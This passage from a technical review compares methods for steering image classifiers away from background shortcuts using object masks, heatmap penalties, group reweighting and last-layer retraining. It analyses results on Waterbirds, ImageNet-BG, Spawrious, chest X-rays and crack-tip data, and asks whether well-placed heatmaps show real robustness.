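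The comparison may be unfair to the penalty methods. Setpal and Liu stress that λ needs careful tuning, but they left it at the default of 1 for GALS and the energy loss. Rao and colleagues used a λ of 0.0005 for the energy loss on a fully annotated set and scaled it up to 0.05 when only 1% of the images had boxes. The two programs may scale the penalty differently, so the λ values aren't strictly comparable. Rao and colleagues' best ResNet-50 scored 56% and 61% on the two unfamiliar pairings with boxes for 1% of the images, while Setpal and Liu's version scored 51% with masks for all of them. Better tuning might close part of the gap to CR-CE.

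Setpal and Liu suspect a different cause for the competing methods' poor results on ImageNet. GALS and the energy loss act on the map for one class, which can change without affecting the prediction if the other classes' maps change in the same way. That could matter with 1,000 classes, but it can't explain CR-CE's 19-point lead on Waterbirds-100, where, as they point out, the maps used by GALS and CR-CE coincide. That lead must come from the form of the loss or from the untuned λ. Applying an energy loss to ContrastiveCAMs, with λ tuned for each dataset, would help separate these explanations.

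A finer grid helped most of the heatmap methods. When Setpal and Liu increased it to 14 by 14 cells, CR-CE reached 79.1% on shifted Waterbirds-100 and 76.8% on ImageNet-BG, where ordinary training scored 74.7%. GALS and the energy loss now also beat ordinary training on ImageNet-BG, with 75.2% and 75.8%. Their earlier failure therefore depended partly on the grid, which is plausible because a coarse cell often contains both object and background. The attention branch network did much worse than ordinary training, with 69.1% on ImageNet-BG and 64.0% on Spawrious.

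### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

Masks can also be used to make new training images. Setpal and Liu cut out each object, pasted it onto a background from another class, and trained on both the originals and the composites. With ordinary cross-entropy and a 7-by-7 grid, this raised accuracy on shifted Waterbirds-100 from 41.7% to 90.6%, compared with 73.3% for CR-CE. Combining the composites with CR-CE gave 92.6%.

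Pasting lowered the accuracy of models trained with ordinary cross-entropy on two other datasets, from 74.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet-BG and from 81.5% to 43.0% on Spawrious. CR-CE also did worse on both when pasting was added.

Pasting works on Waterbirds-100 because the composites imitate the test set, as Setpal and Liu explain, but this doesn't account for the collapse on Spawrious. The hard Spawrious test also puts dogs in settings that were paired with other breeds in training, so many of the composites should have resembled it. Flaws in the composites may have caused the collapse, perhaps because the automatic masks clipped the dogs or left visible edges. Setpal and Liu didn't test this, so the 43% result is weak evidence against varying the backgrounds with better images.

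### Why the gains are so much smaller on ImageNet

Models trained the ordinary way lose 57 points on Waterbirds-100 when the background changes but only 8 on ImageNet-BG, so there is less to recover on ImageNet-BG. CR-CE also recovers a smaller share of the loss there, about 1 of the 8 points, compared with about 32 of the 57 on Waterbirds-100.

The masks also provide less new information on ImageNet. In Waterbirds-100, the training pictures alone don't show whether the label refers to the bird or the scenery, but the masks do. ImageNet already contains many pictures of objects without their usual surroundings. Most hummingbird pictures, for example, show no feeder, so a network has to learn something about hummingbirds to classify them.

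The Spawrious results fit this explanation. In the hard version, the setting narrows the choice to two breeds but doesn't indicate which one is correct, so even a model trained the ordinary way has to learn what the dogs look like. That may be why ordinary training scores 81.5% when the settings are swapped and why CR-CE adds 6 points instead of 32.

The effect of training with object masks also depends on the type of shift. Waterbirds-100 has only two classes, and every unfamiliar background is evidence for the wrong one, so reducing the background's influence removes that evidence. The new backgrounds in ImageNet-BG don't necessarily favour any one of the 999 wrong classes. Focusing on the object also can't make up for damaged cut-outs.

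Results for other networks are mostly similar. ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50 and loses more accuracy on ImageNet-BG, improved there from 58.4% to 62.6% with CR-CE. EfficientNetV2 gained less than 1 point on ImageNet-BG but doubled its accuracy on shifted Waterbirds-100, from 39.3% to 78.6%.

Poor masks can erase a small gain in accuracy. Setpal and Liu randomly rotated, moved and resized the masks until their average IoU with the originals was about 50%. On Waterbirds-100, accuracy under shift fell from 73.3% to 72.6%, which fits their description of the effect as minor degradation. On ImageNet-BG, it fell from 75.8% to 74.9%, almost exactly the accuracy of ordinary training. On Spawrious, it fell from 87.5% to 82.2%, which removed most of the improvement.

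### Chest X-rays

Some medical collections, such as the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues studied, are as badly confounded as Waterbirds-100. Training with lung masks could therefore help a great deal, at least against cues outside the lungs, such as metal markers and annotations.

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) apply this idea to X-rays in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap technique that passes a class's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed, until every pixel has a share. During training, their method penalises the share assigned to the background. Setpal and Liu cite this work but didn't include it in their comparison, so we can't rank it against CR-CE on the same data.

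Penalising a model only for using the area outside the lungs would probably still let it use some cues to the hospital, because Zech and colleagues found these cues across most of an X-ray.

### The cost on familiar pictures

CR-CE lowered accuracy on unshifted images from 98.7% to 94.4% on Waterbirds-100 and from 82.9% to 81.9% on ImageNet. On Hard ImageNet, where the objects are small and the surroundings are especially informative, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.4%, or to 88.5% with the finer grid.

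Setpal and Liu expected some loss of accuracy when the test pictures resemble the training pictures, because the background then often reveals the class. Rao and colleagues found a similar trade-off on VOC and COCO. Most of their guided networks lost some classification performance but produced better-placed heatmaps, though a few improved on both, with F1 gains of up to 1.4 points.

Training with masks doesn't always lower accuracy on unshifted images. CAMAL usually raised it, and CR-CE raised EfficientNetV2's unshifted accuracy on Waterbirds-100 from 91.1% to 94.3%. A mask may help a network learn the object from limited data, which could outweigh the loss of the background in some cases.

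Whether CR-CE improves overall accuracy depends on how often the background is unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier is used on a mix of pictures like those in the shifted and unshifted tests. On Waterbirds-100 with the 7-by-7 grid, CR-CE lowers accuracy by 4.3 points on unshifted pictures and raises it by 31.6 on shifted ones, so overall accuracy improves if more than about 12% of the pictures are shifted. On ImageNet, the loss is 1.1 points and the gain is 0.9, so more than half of the pictures would have to be shifted. With the 14-by-14 grid, about a third would be enough.

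## Can a model be steered off the background without object masks?

Drawing masks or boxes takes time, so researchers have tried other ways to show a network where the object is, including text descriptions of the object, labels that name the background, and masks that a second network learns during training. Each of these should be compared with methods that use no heatmaps and give more weight to rare combinations of object and background.

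### Describing the object in words

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called GALS. A vision-language model such as CLIP compares each training picture with a short text based on the training labels, such as "a photo of a bird", and maps the region that matches the text. The classifier then trains with an added penalty that pulls its Grad-CAM heatmap towards that region.

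In a simple version, the penalty is the total brightness of the heatmap outside the target region. The heatmap for the duck on water is [1, 0; 1, 1]. If CLIP's target region covers only the duck's cell, the penalty is 2, and training pushes the network away from the water. If the region also covers the water, the penalty is 0 and the shortcut stays. CLIP could easily make this mistake, since it recognised a water ouzel from the surrounding water in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments.

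Hundal and colleagues found that regions from CLIP can be badly placed, which they blame on CLIP's training because it aims at broad recognition rather than precise location. As a baseline for CAMAL, they guided networks with such regions. These networks had an average IoU with the object masks of only 2% to 13%, depending on the network and dataset. That measure exaggerates the problem, and the baseline isn't GALS itself.

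Petryk and colleagues checked their heatmaps with the pointing game, which uses only the brightest pixel. Hundal and colleagues object that a map can pass this test and still highlight a lot of background.

Better regions might not be enough, because the loss and the grid also matter. Setpal and Liu gave GALS object masks in place of text-derived regions. With a 7-by-7 grid, this improved accuracy from 90.9% to 93.5% on the easy many-to-many version of Spawrious and from 79.5% to 84.6% on the medium version, but GALS did slightly worse than ordinary training on the hard version. With a 14-by-14 grid, it beat ordinary training on all three versions, scoring 84.1% against 79.8% on the hard one.

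Recent segmentation models such as SAM 3 can also turn text into a mask more directly, by outlining the object named in a prompt. This makes masks much easier to get than they were when Petryk and colleagues designed GALS.

### Labelling the background

Someone who knows which cue is misleading can label it instead of marking the object. For Waterbirds, that means adding "land" or "water" to each training picture. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use these labels to train two networks side by side, one to recognise the bird and one to recognise the background. They penalise overlap between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps:

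loss = bird loss + λ₁ · background loss + λ₂ · S(H_bird, H_background)

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses. H_bird and H_background are the heatmaps for the correct bird and background labels, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and S measures their similarity. The version of S that worked best is the negative of the mean absolute difference (MAE) between the two heatmaps' cells.

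For the duck on water, suppose the bird network's map is [1, 0; 1, 1] and the background network's map is [0, 0; 1, 1]. They differ in one of four cells, so S is −0.25. If the bird network stops using the water, its map becomes [1, 0; 0, 0]. The maps then differ in three cells and S falls to −0.75, so training favours the change.

But the penalty contains no information about where the bird is. If the bird network used the water on the left and the background network used the water on the right, their maps would be [0, 0; 1, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 1]. These maps don't overlap, but the bird network still relies on the water. The MAE score for this arrangement is −0.5, which is worse than the score for using the duck. Cosine similarity, another version of the penalty that the team tested, is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

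Reducing the penalty requires calculating how each weight affects the heatmaps. A Grad-CAM map is itself built from gradients, so the full calculation would need gradients of gradients, which can take a lot of computation. Medina and colleagues avoid this by detaching the gradients, or treating them as fixed numbers during each training step. The feature maps can still change, so the penalty can still alter the heatmap.

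On the last layer of ResNet-50, those gradients are the linear layer's weights divided by the number of cells. With the gradients detached, the penalty can teach the network to respond less to ripples but can't directly lower the weight that the linear layer gives to ripples. Detaching them probably saves little for this network, because only the pooling and one linear layer separate the feature maps from the logit. Training still took about twice as long as usual. The paper attributes this to the heatmaps, but training a second ResNet-50 would account for most of the extra time.

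The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over three runs. DANN trains a network's features so that a second classifier can't predict from them which part of the training data a picture came from.

| Training | Waterbirds | Spawrious (many-to-many, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% ± 21.1 | 54.9% ± 2.5 |
| DANN | 85.4% ± 0.8 | 55.4% ± 9.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.0% ± 1.2 | 54.4% ± 1.4 |
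| eX2L, MAE | 87.5% ± 0.6 | 66.3% ± 8.7 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 86.9% ± 0.6 | 54.1% ± 7.8 |
| eX2L, cosine | 85.7% ± 0.7 | 64.3% ± 13.3 |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 46.1% ± 11.9 |
| eX2L, Jensen-Shannon distance | 85.1% ± 2.3 | 38.0% ± 36.1 |

On Waterbirds, the best version of eX2L beats Group DRO by 1.5 points, but three of the five versions do slightly worse. eX2L's large lead over ordinary training is misleading because the baseline is unusually weak. Jo and colleagues report 62.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because Medina and colleagues regrouped the pictures into two environments with different shares of land and water scenes.

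On Spawrious, the MAE version scores 10.9 points higher than DANN, the closest competing method. Each was run only three times and the results varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval for this lead runs from −10 to 31 points. Results also depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure, and the average over all five versions is 53.8%, about the same as ordinary training.

The MAE version averaged 82.2% accuracy on this test, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. Setpal and Liu reached 81.5% on the same test with ordinary training, so much of the gain might disappear against a stronger baseline.

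Results with other networks are inconclusive. ConvNeXt-Base, a larger network, had a worst-group accuracy of 50.4% with eX2L, 47.7% with Group DRO and 34.4% with ordinary training. Medina and colleagues take this as a sign that eX2L benefits from more capable networks, but eX2L was less accurate with ConvNeXt-Base than with ResNet-50, and its lead over Group DRO was smaller. With AlexNet, all three methods scored below 4%.

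### Separating the sampling from the heatmap penalty

eX2L also changes which pictures the network sees. Ordinary training draws pictures at random, so common combinations dominate. eX2L gives each combination of class and background the same chance of being drawn. On Waterbirds, half of the water scenes that the network sees then contain landbirds, and the background no longer predicts the label. Cross-entropy stops rewarding the shortcut, whether or not there is a heatmap penalty.

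The drawback is that a large network could memorise the rare pictures, because it would see them so often. On the standard training set, the 56 waterbirds on land would make up a quarter of the pictures sampled, so each would appear about 21 times in every 4,795 draws.

The paper's appendix compares random and even sampling for 11 similarity measures, all with the heatmap penalty on. The table combines those results with the main Waterbirds results.

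| | Random sampling | Even sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap penalty | 23.7% | Not tested |
| Heatmap penalty | 15.8% to 53.4% | 79.7% to 85.7% |

The lower row shows the range of worst-group accuracy on the validation set, while the 23.7% comes from the test set, so the rows are only roughly comparable. With the penalty on, switching from random to even sampling raised the average from 29% to 84%. With random sampling, adding the penalty raised accuracy only from 23.7% to an average of 29%, which is well within the variation between ordinary runs. MAE did best among the runs with random sampling, at 53.4%, so the penalty may have some effect of its own.

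Medina and colleagues didn't test sampling the groups evenly without the penalty, which would have isolated the heatmaps' contribution. Group DRO is the nearest substitute because it also samples the groups evenly, although it then adjusts their weights. Its score of 86.0% suggests that balancing the groups explains nearly all of eX2L's improvement on Waterbirds.

Spawrious is different because the combinations of object and background in the hard test never occur in training, so sampling can't supply them. Group DRO did no better than ordinary training there. If eX2L's gain on Spawrious is real, the heatmap penalty is a more likely cause than the sampling.

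### When the cue is on the object

Medina and colleagues also tested eX2L on CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Colour predicts the label in training, but the relationship reverses in the test set. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only the digit's shape can score about 75%. Worst-group accuracy was 25.1% with ordinary training, 63.8% with Group DRO and 67.6% with the best version of eX2L.

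It isn't clear how separating two heatmaps could help here, because the colour and the shape are in the same place. It might help because any stroke shows the colour, while only certain parts of a digit show which digit it is, so the colour network could use one part and the shape network another. But the strokes that show the shape are coloured too, so moving the heatmap onto them wouldn't remove the colour cue.

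A simpler explanation is even sampling, which shows the network red and green equally often in each class. The appendix supports this. With the penalty and random sampling, worst-group accuracy on the validation set was 0% to 22%, no better than ordinary training. With even sampling, it was 55% to 68%.

The same problem arises with blond hair in CelebA, where the misleading cue is gender. Hair color and gender both involve the head, so some overlap between their heatmaps is legitimate. Medina and colleagues suggest that MAE penalizes this overlap too heavily and that cosine similarity is more suitable. Cosine similarity scored higher, at 84.1% compared with 82.6%, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Group DRO also scored 84.1%.

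### Learning the mask during training

ALIGN needs neither masks nor background labels. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, train a small second network, the masker, to find the part of each picture that matters for the classifier's answer. If *M* is the mask and *p* is the classifier's probability for the correct class, the masker tries to make this difference as close to 1 as possible:

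d = p(picture inside M) − p(picture outside M)

A good mask keeps the evidence the classifier needs and leaves little of it outside. Two further terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier trains alone for 200 steps, and then the two networks take turns. The masker updates its mask, and the classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM map to that mask.

The masker can pick up the classifier's shortcut because it learns what matters from the classifier. In the duck example, the duck adds 1 to the waterbird logit and the water adds 2. If the landbird logit is 0, the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 73% from the duck alone and 88% from the water alone. A mask over the duck scores −0.15, while a mask over the water scores 0.15. Unless the preference for small masks outweighs this difference, the masker will select the water, and the classifier will then learn to keep its heatmap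 on the water. Dammu and Shah's method for detecting shortcuts has a similar weakness.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, and on camera-trap pictures from four locations in the Terra Incognita data. They trained a ResNet-18 on one collection or location and tested it on each of the others, giving 12 train-test pairs per dataset. The table shows the average accuracy over those pairs. SGT, SGDrop and DRE are earlier methods that use the classifier's own explanations in training, without masks.

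| Training | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| SGT | 63.4% | 33.7% |
| SGDrop | 60.5% | 34.5% |
| DRE | 64.2% | 32.7% |
| ALIGN | 65.9% | 31.8% |

These averages don't support the paper's claim that ALIGN consistently outperforms the other methods. ALIGN beat ordinary training in eight of the 12 VLCS pairs and six of the 12 Terra Incognita pairs. Its largest gain and largest loss on VLCS were both in tests on Caltech101, where accuracy rose from 90.0% to 96.6% for a network trained on LabelMe and fell from 73.4% to 65.8% for one trained on SUN09. On Terra Incognita, its small average lead over ordinary training comes entirely from one pair, where accuracy rose from 18.8% to 43.0%.

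The results are different when measured by AUC. ALIGN's average was higher than ordinary training's on Terra Incognita (53% compared with 48%) but slightly lower on VLCS. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for any of these results.

When Hong and colleagues switched off the part of ALIGN that matches the heatmap to the mask, the results were identical to DRE's, apparently because ALIGN takes its remaining regularisation from DRE. The difference between the two methods is therefore a fair estimate of the learned mask's effect. ALIGN's accuracy was 1.7 points higher than DRE's on VLCS and 0.9 points lower on Terra Incognita.

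The team also tried other masks, this time testing on new pictures from the same collections. SAM, an earlier segmentation model that had no information about the task, sometimes outlined a dog's surroundings and left out the dog. On all four VLCS collections, training with SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than training without masks. This fits the paper's argument that poor masks do harm.

Using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave higher accuracy than SAM on all four collections, which is harder to reconcile with that argument. On VOC2007, accuracy with brightness masks was 86.90%, practically the same as ALIGN's 86.91%. Brightness is a poor guide to where an object is, so some of the small gains from these masks may have nothing to do with locating objects.

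### Giving more weight to the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) uses the same information as eX2L, a class and a background label for each training picture, but no heatmaps. Sagawa and colleagues designed it to minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the largest value of L_g over all groups g

where L_g is the average loss on group *g*. Training doesn't switch abruptly from one group to another. Each group has a weight, which the algorithm multiplies by *e* to the power of the group's loss times a step size. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, a step size of 1 changes their weights to 27% and 73%. The next update to the network then depends mostly on the harder group.

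Group DRO stops working if the network memorises the training pictures, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is no clear worst group to improve, even if the network still fails on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong regularisation, which makes memorising harder.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) change even less of the network in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last linear layer, and retrain that layer on a set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. The earlier layers are frozen, so retraining doesn't change the feature maps for a picture.

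The duck on land, which the original network mistook for a landbird, shows how this can work. Suppose retraining raises the bird map's weight for "waterbird" from 1 to 3 and sets every land and water weight to 0. The waterbird logit is then 3 and the landbird logit is 0, so the network classifies the duck correctly. The waterbird heatmap before the ReLU changes from [1, 0; −1, −1] to [3, 0; 0, 0], although the network still detects the land as strongly as before.

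Jo and colleagues tested a version that takes its balanced pictures from the training set. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with results from both teams.

| Team | Training | Waterbirds | CMNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and colleagues | Ordinary | 23.7% | 25.1% | 39.6% |
| Medina and colleagues | Group DRO | 86.0% | 63.8% | 84.1% |
| Medina and colleagues | eX2L, best version | 87.5% | 67.6% | 84.1% |
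| Jo and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.6% | 3.4% | 47.7% |
| Jo and colleagues | Group DRO | 90.6% | 73.1% | 89.3% |
| Jo and colleagues | Last layer only | 90.2% | 59.8% | 80.7% |

Group DRO scored 5 to 9 points higher in Jo and colleagues' experiments than in Medina and colleagues', enough to beat the best version of eX2L on all three datasets. The two teams prepared the data differently, so this doesn't prove that Group DRO is better. But eX2L's lead of a point or two on Waterbirds is smaller than the effect of changing the experimental set-up.

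On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.2%. Average accuracy barely changed, at 97.0% compared with 97.3%, while Group DRO's average was 92.7%. The ordinary network must therefore have already contained most of the information it needed to recognise waterbirds on land, and its mistakes came largely from how the last layer weighted that information.

Medina and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a network can represent the background clearly but give it little weight in the decision. The distance between the networks' internal features for land and water scenes was 144 for ordinary training, 128 for Group DRO and 20 for eX2L. The comparison is rough because such distances depend on the overall scale of the features. Still, Group DRO came within 1.5 points of eX2L's worst-group accuracy, even though its features for the two kinds of scene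 were much further apart.

The features may be good partly because of pretraining. Experiments on Waterbirds usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the network can recognise parts of birds before it sees any Waterbirds pictures. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds might learn weaker bird features, and retraining its last layer would then help less.

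Last-layer retraining was less successful on the other datasets, where it did 13 points worse than Group DRO on CMNIST and 9 points worse on CelebA. In CMNIST, colour predicts the noisy training labels better than shape does, so the ordinary network may never have learned the shapes well, and a new last layer can only use features the network has already learned.

The small balanced set is another weakness. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 pictures, so a balanced sample has only 224, and the last layer may overfit them. When Jo and colleagues rotated the rarest group of digits by 90 degrees only in the test, worst-group accuracy was 28.0% with last-layer retraining and 65.9% with Group DRO. On the altered CelebA, where the blond men wear glasses only in the test, last-layer retraining scored 50.3%.

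These methods also need at least a few pictures of each rare combination. Waterbirds-100 has no waterbirds on land to sample more often, weight more heavily or use to retrain the last layer, but masks and boxes can still help there. If someone can find and label a few dozen pictures of ducks in woods, though, those pictures may help more than the same number of boxes. With about 50 boxes, Rao and colleagues' best ResNet-50 reached 56.1% on Waterbirds-100. Last-layer retraining reached 90.2% on ordinary Waterbirds, where the rarest group has 56 pictures. The comparison favours retraining somewhat, because ordinary Waterbirds also has more than 180 landbirds on water.

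## If the heatmap moves onto the object, has the model stopped using the background?

A heatmap that has moved onto the object does not prove that the network has stopped using the background or will do better on new pictures. Papers on guided training usually report how accuracy changed and how far the heatmap moved onto the object, and the change in the heatmap is often much larger. CAMAL, for example, moved heatmaps much closer to the object masks but raised accuracy only modestly.

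Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to ignore everything outside a mask, then checked whether the networks with the best-placed heatmaps also performed best on shifted images.

### Crosses and X-rays

In the simplest task, the network classifies artificial pictures as having one cross or two. Every training picture also contains a small box, at the bottom left if there is one cross and at the bottom right if there are two. The test pictures swap the corners, so a network that relies on the box ranks every pair of pictures wrongly and has an AUC of 0.

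The other two tasks use real chest X-rays. Viviano and colleagues created a spurious cue in each by choosing which patients to include. In the hospital task, the network is trained to detect an enlarged heart in images from two public collections, the NIH's and PadChest. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, but in the test 90% came from the NIH. The mask is a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, where the two sources visibly differ.

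In the view task, the network is trained to detect pneumonia. In the training set, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had one projection (AP or PA), and in the test set 90% had the other. The masks are boxes that radiologists drew around the signs of disease.

### GradMask and ActDiff

GradMask is close to the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it uses the gap between the two logits. If *M* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, the penalty is

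penalty = ‖ (1 − M) · ∂|y₀ − y₁| / ∂x ‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

ActDiff doesn't use a heatmap at all. It makes a second copy of each training picture with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, then compares the network's internal features for the two copies:

penalty = ‖ h(x) − h(x_shuffled) ‖

Here *h* is the list of features the last layer uses to classify the picture. In the duck example, the bird map and the water map both average 1. If shuffling destroys the ripples, the water map's average falls to 0, so the penalty is 1. Training can lower the penalty by making the network respond less to ripples. But shuffling keeps every pixel's brightness, so the network can still use the background's overall brightness without increasing the penalty.

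The team also tested Ross and colleagues' penalty and an adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to predict from the features whether a picture has a shuffled background. As a simple control, they trained networks only on the shuffled copies, without a penalty. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks for each method and dataset.

The heatmaps came from input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, not Grad-CAM. The IoU was computed between the mask and an equal number of the heatmap's brightest pixels.

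### Where heatmaps and performance came apart

With the crosses, heatmaps were a good guide to test performance, except in the control. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0, and across the trained networks, better overlap between the heatmap and the crosses went with a higher AUC. The control networks, trained on shuffled copies, did well on the test although their heatmaps still highlighted the box. Their training images never contained an intact box, so they could not learn which label it predicted.

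The relationship broke down on the X-rays. The IoU figures in the table are for integrated gradients.

| Training | Hospital task, AUC | Hospital task, IoU | View task, AUC | View task, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
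| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no spurious cue in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best result, but its heatmaps overlapped least with the disease. GradMask had the highest overlap when measured with input gradients (0.17, compared with 0.10 for ordinary training). Its AUC of 0.49 was a large improvement on 0.20 but no better than guessing. In a reversed test, an AUC near 0.5 can mean that evidence from the disease and evidence from the view roughly cancel out.

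In the hospital task, training on shuffled copies gave the highest average AUC. Overlap rose slightly for integrated gradients but fell slightly for input gradients and occlusion. ActDiff's heatmaps improved the most, but its AUC rose by only 0.03, which could be chance given the variation between runs.

The last row gives a comparison for the hospital result. Networks trained on data without the spurious cue had an AUC of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.42. ActDiff's heatmaps overlapped the mask more, with an IoU of 0.58, but its AUC was only 0.73. Someone who chose between the two by looking at heatmaps would pick the network with the lower AUC.

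The same row also shows that heatmaps have some use. Among the ordinarily trained networks, those trained without the cue had a higher AUC and better overlap in both tasks, much as Serianni and colleagues found on Waterbirds. This relationship did not hold across different training methods, which are what papers on guided training compare.

Overlap is also a rough measure in the view task. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image, a random map has an IoU of about 0.05, so most of the networks may have scored close to chance. Viviano and colleagues also report that ActDiff's average heatmap seemed to move away from the shoulders and abdomen and towards the lungs. If a network uses the whole lung instead of the shoulders, its heatmap can still overlap poorly with a small box. ActDiff's low IoU therefore doesn't show that it was using the wrong part of the image.

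The team also averaged the heatmaps separately for correct and incorrect predictions. The two averages clearly differed for the crosses, but the team saw no obvious difference for the X-rays.

### Why a well-placed heatmap didn't help more

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask that also occurs outside it. Its filters would then respond to the area outside the mask at test time, even though training discouraged this. They also point out that masking does not address misleading cues inside the mask.

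Cues inside the mask are a good explanation for the hospital task. Zech and colleagues found clues to the hospital across most of an X-ray, so a network can recognise the hospital from the middle of the image. ActDiff raised the IoU between the circle and the occlusion maps, which don't depend on gradients, from 0.41 to 0.62. This suggests that the network relied more on the centre of the image. The heatmaps may therefore have shown the correct location of the evidence, even though the network still used clues to the hospital.

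Some of the results depend on how the team tuned the methods. They chose λ using validation images with the same reversed cue as the test images. A developer who didn't know about the cue wouldn't have such images. When the validation images had the same skew as the training images and λ was fixed at 1, ActDiff's AUC in the view task was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. The gains in the hospital task mostly remained, with AUCs of 0.74 for GradMask and 0.78 for shuffled copies, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training.

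Ross and colleagues' penalty may not have had a fair test either. In both X-ray tasks with a spurious cue, the search selected the smallest λ in its range, so the penalty probably had little effect.

ActDiff's improvement in the view task may not come from its penalty. When the team extended the search to much smaller values of λ, the penalty's weight, the selected value was about 10⁻¹² and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. A penalty weighted so lightly should hardly affect training. Other differences from ordinary training, such as a learning rate several hundred times lower, could explain the improvement. This weakens the case for ActDiff, but not the finding that a network can do much better on shifted images without better overlap.

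Several methods lowered the AUC when the data contained no spurious cue. In the view task, it fell from 0.76 with ordinary training to 0.65 with the adversarial method, 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with shuffled copies. In the hospital task, ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63, but the wider search for λ brought it back to 0.93. GradMask stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training in both tasks.

Viviano and colleagues doubt that heatmaps are useful for diagnosing whether a model has overfitted. They tested only small medical datasets with large shifts, and they note that other settings might show a stronger relationship. They didn't test Grad-CAM, so the exact figures may not apply to it, but the explanation based on cues inside the mask applies to any heatmap.

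### When training acts on the heatmap itself

A heatmap is even weaker evidence if the training loss included a penalty on its background values. Any change that makes the background darker on the map lowers the penalty, and ignoring the background is only one such change.

Take network B from the earlier table, which uses only the background (the right-hand cell) to choose between the classes. Suppose a penalty equals the brightness of the waterbird heatmap in the background cell. Training could remove the penalty in two ways:

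| Network | Waterbird map | Landbird map | Probability of waterbird | Cross-entropy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | [2, 3] | [2, 0] | 95% | 0.05 | 3 |
| Ignores the background | [2, 0] | [2, 0] | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Hides the background | [2, 0] | [2, −3] | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |

The network in the last row has the lowest total loss. Its waterbird heatmap lies entirely on the bird, but the water still decides the prediction. The example is deliberately extreme because the bird doesn't help separate the classes. In a real network, learning more about birds during training might be easier. Setpal and Liu's CR-CE would still penalise the network in the last row, but not one whose earlier layers had mixed the background into the object's cells.

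Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) note in *DiffGradCAM* that someone can also deliberately train a network to produce misleading heatmaps without reducing its accuracy.

If training penalises a model's heatmap, an improvement in the same kind of heatmap mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Drawing the final heatmaps with a different method helps only a little if both methods use the same feature maps.

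### Guiding heatmaps to the wrong place

A useful control is to deliberately guide some networks towards the wrong region. If they improve as much as the correctly guided ones, the benefit doesn't come from the location they were guided to. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) ran this control in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*. Their networks mark the tip of a growing crack in a metal sheet, using measurements of how far each point on the surface has moved.

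The physically correct targets come from a formula for the stress around a crack tip. One version marks the high-stress area with a sharp border, and the other fades out gradually. The misleading targets are a square in the bottom right corner and a pair of fading patches in the two right-hand corners. The team trained ten networks for each target, using Grad-CAM++ in the loss, and ten without guidance.

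| Target for the heatmap | Validation loss | Valid outputs on the most shifted data | Deletion score before guidance | Deletion score after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, sharp border | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Misleading square | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Misleading corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.72 | 86% | – | 0.60 |

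The correct targets gave a lower, and therefore better, validation loss than either the misleading targets or ordinary training. Both differences are statistically significant, so the location of the target mattered. The misleading targets didn't make the networks worse than ordinary training, even though the heatmaps moved visibly towards the corners. Talies and colleagues suggest that all four targets drew the networks away from noisy measurements along the crack, and that the corners still contain some information about the stress.

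The results on shifted data are less clear. The stress field with a sharp border did best, but the gradual version of that field did worse than both misleading targets. The measure is also weak because it counts an output as valid if the network marks exactly one connected patch, wherever that patch is. A network that always marked the wrong place could score 100%.

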